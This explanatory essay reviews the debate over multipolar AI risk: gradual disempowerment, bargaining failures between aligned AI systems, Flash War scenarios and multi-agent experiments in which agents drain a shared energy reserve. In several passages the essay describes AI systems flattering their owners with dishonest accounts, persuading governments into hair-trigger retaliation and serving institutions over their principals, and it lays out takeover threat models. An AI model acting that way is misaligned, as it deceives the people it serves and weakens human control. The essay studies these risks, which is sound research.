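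In this scenario, humanity can die out even though every AI does what its owner wants. But most owners still want to live, so the minority has to overpower or outgrow them. Spending less on people would not be enough to do this by 2050. In the model with a growing cost, if everyone else spent 1 per cent of their wealth on people each year, a group that started with 5 per cent of the world's wealth and spent nothing on people would take about 290 years to reach half. It would get there in 20 years only if everyone else spent about 15 per cent. Critch's timetable therefore depends on other things, such as the majority copying the minority or failing to notice what the minority is doing.

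One commenter argued that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The commenter saw the difficulty as getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on how to stop it, and thought AI could help with both. Critch proposed protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, and giving them enough political influence to defend human interests. Another commenter asked how people would keep that influence without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, they would have to keep some of that power, and he gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of doing so.

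### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could push out human interests even if nobody wants or accepts extinction. Economies and states, it argues, serve people partly because they need people to function. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American economic output has gone to paying workers, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for around 70 per cent of spending. If AI takes over the work, companies no longer need to attract workers, and states funded by taxes on AI profits have little reason to represent their citizens. Firms that insist on strict human oversight lose to firms that don't. These changes reinforce each other, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers'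 intentions is not enough to stop this.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A slowly falling share, as in Christiano's example, leads only to relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment requires the prices of necessities to rise faster than people's incomes.

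Rob Wiblin, who interviewed David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, for the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025, objected that if people own all the AI systems, they also get the profits. Tom Davidson developed this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that wages would disappear, but income from capital would still go to the people who own it. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. He also saw no reason that competition would lead to AI systems owning their own capital. To compete, an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without checking on it, and still keep the money. Davidson expected this to leave a small number of people with enormous power, but not to disempower everyone. He thought there were coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved, but guessed that they were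 a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights and to collect taxes for them. He pointed out that British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name, but the king now has little say over how the money is used. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The history still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a formal title to income doesn't guarantee control over it.

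The paper's defenders also questioned whom the AI systems would be aligned with. Organisations develop and deploy most AI, and Kulveit expected a government's systems to serve the state as an institution, not the people nominally in charge. He thought leaders already often serve their organisations more than they direct them. Davidson asked why those leaders wouldn't anticipate this and change the systems' goals. If a company's AI served the company at the expense of its board and shareholders, Christiano could call it misaligned with its principals unless the board had knowingly asked for this, and it is hard to see why a board would.

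Another exchange about the paper also concerned the cost of caring for people. One defender imagined two teams competing for power. The first asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week, and the second adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would survive, but without its humans in control. A critic replied that the second team's AI could pursue power in the same way and leave only the final use of the resources to its humans. He estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1 per cent of world output. Another commenter answered that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take closer to 100 per cent of today's output, and that an investor would prefer a company staffed entirely by AI to one that also paid a person. The critic accepted that everyone might soon be out of work, but thought some people could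 still keep control and cheaply support the rest. That is a much better argument that humans would survive than that most people would keep their influence.

Davidson suggested that, at worst, the leaders could survive by sitting in a bunker or storing scans of their brains while their AI systems competed, and then take control of the resources. This applies Shulman's strategy of waiting to a handful of people and would not protect anyone else.

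Davidson also tried to build the strongest argument that gradual disempowerment could happen even if alignment were solved. Developers could make truthful AI but might not sell it, because customers and governments prefer flattering accounts of what they are doing, and then nobody would be warned. A minority might still insist on honest systems, but if it owned less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, it could not outvote or outspend the rest. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he doubted that honest AI would be at such a severe commercial disadvantage, since AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it.

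Another criticism, from *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), is that the paper's framework relies on today's institutions being aligned well enough with people to correct their own mistakes. If they aren't, people may have less influence to lose, and reforms that depend on those institutions may not work.

In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Duvenaud compared humanity to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely work for them. Other humans serve no monkey, and they become richer because they can spend that time on their own growth. The cost of living space rises with the economy. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then rent ruins them. If every human in the city worked for a monkey, any rent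 would go to other monkeys, and some of them would stay rich.

Duvenaud granted that AI systems aligned with a person or organisation would eventually start working on this problem for their principals, a point he credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others. He was not certain they would fail. He thought the outcome depended on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

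## Would aligned AI systems make the agreements that prevent disaster?

Critch did not expect collective action problems to solve themselves. When Christiano pressed him about the Production Web, Critch called its ending a bargaining failure, an outcome that all the parties like less than another they could have agreed on. He mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle to a deal between the companies' boards, since it can forbid deals between competitors.

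Christiano agreed that an aligned system "isn't automatically successful at bargaining", but he expected reasonably aligned AI systems to have much the same trouble coordinating as people have now. Critch thought the coordination problem for AI systems was different in kind, or at least tied to the risk of extinction in a distinctive way.

### Two AI systems that mostly care about people

One commenter offered Critch an example to check what he meant. Two advanced AI systems each have the objective 0.9 × human values + 0.1 × control of resources. Training has taught them to play Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the only equilibrium, they compete for resources so ruthlessly that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, even though each system is "pretty much aligned".

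The commenter gave no payoffs, so the numbers below are illustrative. Each system can either grab resources or restrain itself. A grab lowers human welfare by 1 and moves 10 units of control from the rival to the grabber. If both systems grab, the transfers cancel out, but human welfare falls by 2.

| Choices | Human welfare | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
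| Only A grabs | −1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Only B grabs | −1 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Both grab | −2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

Whatever B does, A gets 0.1 more by grabbing, and the same is true for B. So both grab and end up with −1.8, although they could have had 0.

Whether this failure is misalignment depends on where the systems' 0.1 preference for control came from. If the owners care only about human welfare and the preference is a training error, the failure is misalignment, and fixing the error prevents it. But if the owners are two governments that each want some control at the other's expense, the systems represent them accurately, and alignment alone doesn't prevent the disaster. The governments also need to reach an agreement.

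In the first case, developers don't have to remove the error entirely. If a system puts weight w on control, it gains by grabbing only when 10w exceeds 1 − w, which means w must be above 1/11, or about 0.091. At 0.09, both systems would restrain themselves. This fits Christiano's view that progress on alignment directly reduces the danger. But the threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a grab moved 1,000 units of control, a weight of 0.001 would be enough to cause the disaster. A system could therefore behave well in ordinary business and still be dangerous in a contest for most of the world's resources. That is a good reason to share Critch's distrust of "aligned" as a yes-or-no label.

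The commenter doubted the example. An AI that chose its plans by predicting what people would approve of would not play the ruinous equilibrium, because people wouldn't approve of it. Its bargaining ability should improve along with its other abilities. Systems that bargain badly should also be worse at acquiring resources, so they might cripple each other before they could take over an economy. The Production Web seems to require systems that can bargain over some of their aims and not others. Critch did describe it that way, with firms that make deals about production but fail to make deals about protecting human values. In the game, though, the terms of the deal are very simple, and the hard part is knowing that the other side will keep it.

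### Leaving the bargaining to the AI

Kosoy had granted from the start that AI systems serving different users might interact in ways that leave everyone worse off, and that better design might prevent this. Critch replied that this was what he had in mind. But Kosoy thought Critch's case for researching the problem had a weakness, because people who already had aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI for them. Kosoy also argued that uncooperative systems would have an incentive to make themselves cooperative, even if they saw only a small chance that their peers would do the same. Kosoy wanted more research on these questions, but thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would also solve cooperation.

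In the game above, suppose each system can inspect the other's design, and a converted system restrains itself only when its rival also appears to be converted. Converting changes a system's payoff from −1.8 to 0 if the rival's conversion is genuine, or to −1.9 if the rival is faking and grabs anyway. Converting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival is genuine exceeds 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent.

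However, a system that can fake its conversion does even better, because it gets 0.1 against a genuine convert. If faking is easy, everyone fakes and the deal collapses. Kosoy's argument works only if rivals can verify each other's designs. Critch had this kind of problem in mind when he said that progress on AI bargaining would involve a lot of work on transparency. Aligned AI might be able to do that work, but it would have to finish before the contest began.

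Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives in the Production Web wouldn't arrange a deal. Several of them could independently warn their boards about where the acceleration was heading, propose a scheme for slowing down, and negotiate it with the other companies. This is a strong objection to Critch's story, since even a board that has stopped checking in can read an urgent message.

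In a more ambitious version, from the forecast *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders it later receives. One commenter cited this to argue that coordination would be easy once alignment was solved. But a story can't show that, and each country would have to make sure that the other's AI hadn't hidden something in the shared design.

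### Honest advisers and a few powerful governments

Shulman's argument relies less on clever agreements. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion, and that the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

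Shulman argued that if alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie about a coming extermination, superintelligent advisers will warn leaders that everyone, including them, is about to die. The advisers could help a government stop a domestic AI company that was trying to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of governments could force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to accept large losses and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He compared their motivation to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders are protecting themselves, and contrasted it with climate policy, where much of the benefit goes to other people. He thought this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

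Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up control of their technology, and offered his own estimates. Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a fatal race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures gradually give up control until humanity dies out against its will, and at most about a 3 per cent chance to a single power taking over the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have given about three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly and governments were pressing for regulation.

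Shulman accepted that the United States and China, even with aligned AI advisers, might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks in a race. He thought they probably wouldn't, though he didn't give a percentage. But he found it very hard to see how competition between company boards could lead to extinction without an extreme failure of single-single alignment. He thought reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

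Critch's 10 per cent doesn't contradict this, since it includes races in which countries hand control to misaligned AI because it is faster. Shulman also considered competition the main reason anyone would give such systems so much freedom. We can't compare their views without Critch's estimate for a world where each AI serves its owner, which he didn't give.

### Flash War

Shulman's advisers have to be competent as well as honest, which matters most in Critch's stories about war. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons and deter an attack. In version 1a of Flash War, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In version 1b, human teams watch the system's output under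 public orders to retaliate, and the malfunction misleads one of the teams. Critch accepted that both versions could be called accidents and that more reliable detectors would help, but he considered deterring threats with threats an equally essential cause.

Neither version needs an AI with bad motives, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's comment that the stories in Critch's post "would basically be resolved" if single-single alignment worked well. A commenter gave Shulman a harder variant, in which the systems have more responsibility. Governments delegate military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are much less competent than their owners believe. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments to retaliate and, in good faith, persuade their governments that this is the safest strategy. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for people to intervene,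 or leaders decide that the AI is still their best hope of winning.

Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected that an AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons could forecast the danger. Bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction, but the AI should have been warning its owners with calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time.

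The commenter replied that leaders might see the systems do well in other fields and wrongly assume they were good at this one too, and that competition could make leaders deploy the systems before testing them. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge the systems correctly, it might be because cooperation research had given them simulations and other tools for testing how AI behaves in a conflict.

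Calibration is also hard to check for an event that has never happened. Even a perfect forecast might not be enough to prevent disaster. A government that learns it has a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war each year may keep its weapons on alert because it thinks standing down would be worse.

The behaviour of current models gives some reason to doubt the advisers' judgement. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated international crises. But Singer thinks people worry too much about AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. We can't learn from a simulated crisis whether a government would give a model the power to launch them.

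### What language-model agents do with shared resources

Agents can also do damage by following reasonable instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that ruin a shared resource while each rationally pursues its own principal's objective. Agents drawing water from one reservoir for different users might together empty it, and an agent that held back would lose out to the rest. The paper proposes enforcing limits on all of them through a shared governance framework.

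Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) shared an energy reserve. Each agent had spare electricity by day, needed electricity at night, and was told to keep its own supply going. It could store energy privately, add some to the reserve, reduce its demand or draw on the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate or see each other's past contributions and withdrawals. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly if the agents had drawn it down too far.

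When demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest refill rate, all three models preserved it. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, over the first 12 rounds the groups asked, on average, for 1.04 to 1.48 times as much energy as the reserve could replace. Between rounds 5 and 7, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, and the same agents later received worse service. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, even purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they had valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's, but the real agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future.

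Each agent was trying to do what its instructions asked, which may be enough for intent alignment in Christiano's sense. But it served its principal badly, because its own supply suffered. The failure looks more like short-sightedness than a real conflict of interest, so more capable models might avoid it. The agents also had no way to make an agreement, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would have made one.

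*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that models were almost too cooperative in a different game. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below the target of 120, then with probability p a catastrophe destroys everything they have kept. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is at least one half. At a risk of 10 per cent, players keep 36 units on average if nobody contributes and 20 if they split the target equally.

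Across 3,950 games with five models, most of the models hardly reacted to the risk. Four contributed roughly an equal share whenever the risk was above zero, and four also contributed when there was no risk. Several identified the better strategy when asked, but their contributions changed little.

The standard prompt didn't include the player's goals, so these models were cooperating by default, not following a principal's wishes. When told that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk.

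Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six agents, copying favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. Within a single group, whoever contributes less than the others always earns more than they do, but in a larger population, a model that contributes too little also loses earnings when it makes its own groups fail. A race between two or three great powers looks more like the single group, which gives Critch some support. But copying whoever earns most is a crude stand-in for how owners would choose, because owners could see that the whole group was about to lose everything.

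### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between the people developing AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though he opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies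 it is supposed to restrain.

Here, rival companies saw the danger of racing and said so publicly, without advice from superintelligent AI. That counts against any story in which nobody proposes a deal. But wanting an agreement is much easier than making one that holds. In the two-AI game, any expected penalty above 0.1 would make restraint the better choice for both sides, and a law could impose that penalty. A law would also avoid the antitrust problem of a private deal between competitors. However, an American law would leave Chinese companies free to keep racing, so the governments would still have to make the kind of bargain Shulman expected.

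### Which research should come first?

Critch expected companies to pay for alignment research anyway, so he wanted new researchers to work on bargaining. Christiano had several reasons not to wait for the companies. Few people were working on alignment in 2021, so each could make a large proportional difference. Research fields are hard to expand quickly, so early work and training are valuable even if huge investment comes later. AI might also advance too fast for anyone to solve the problems just in time. He also doubted that commercial incentives would make systems safe enough.

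Critch thought relations between rival owners would strongly affect what they wanted their AI systems to do, so making the systems obedient would leave much of the danger in place. He also worried that hardly anyone studied both extinction risk and group behaviour in technical terms. He expected researchers concerned with extinction to neglect these problems for another three to five years. He gave smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as an example of how a technical idea can change cooperation, though he didn't claim they would save the world. He said he would favour alignment research if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they wanted.

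Shulman doubted that research on multi-agent reinforcement learning was especially useful, because aligned systems could do it once they were smart enough. But Christiano's point about timing also applies to methods for verifying agreements between rival AI systems, which may arrive too late if progress is fast and research fields grow slowly.

Christiano and Critch agreed on more than their priorities suggest. Both thought the world would be better if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI research to make this easier could be worthwhile even for someone who cared only about preventing extinction. Critch admitted that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to sacrifice it. He thought that, for any given release date, better alignment and better tools for cooperation would both help and would complement each other. They also agreed that improving cooperation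 was probably more worthwhile than giving people bigger brains but less worthwhile than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch added the small caveat that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, such as the belief that the other side will cheat.

Rohin Shah, who summarised both men's stories for the Alignment Newsletter, was the commenter who said that the Production Web requires failures of both coordination and intent alignment, a view Critch accepted. Shah thought the same of Christiano's story. He guessed that additional technical researchers would do more good working on intent alignment, but thought a researcher's interest in a topic mattered more. He later told Critch that their conversations had convinced him it wasn't very important to work out which topic was better.
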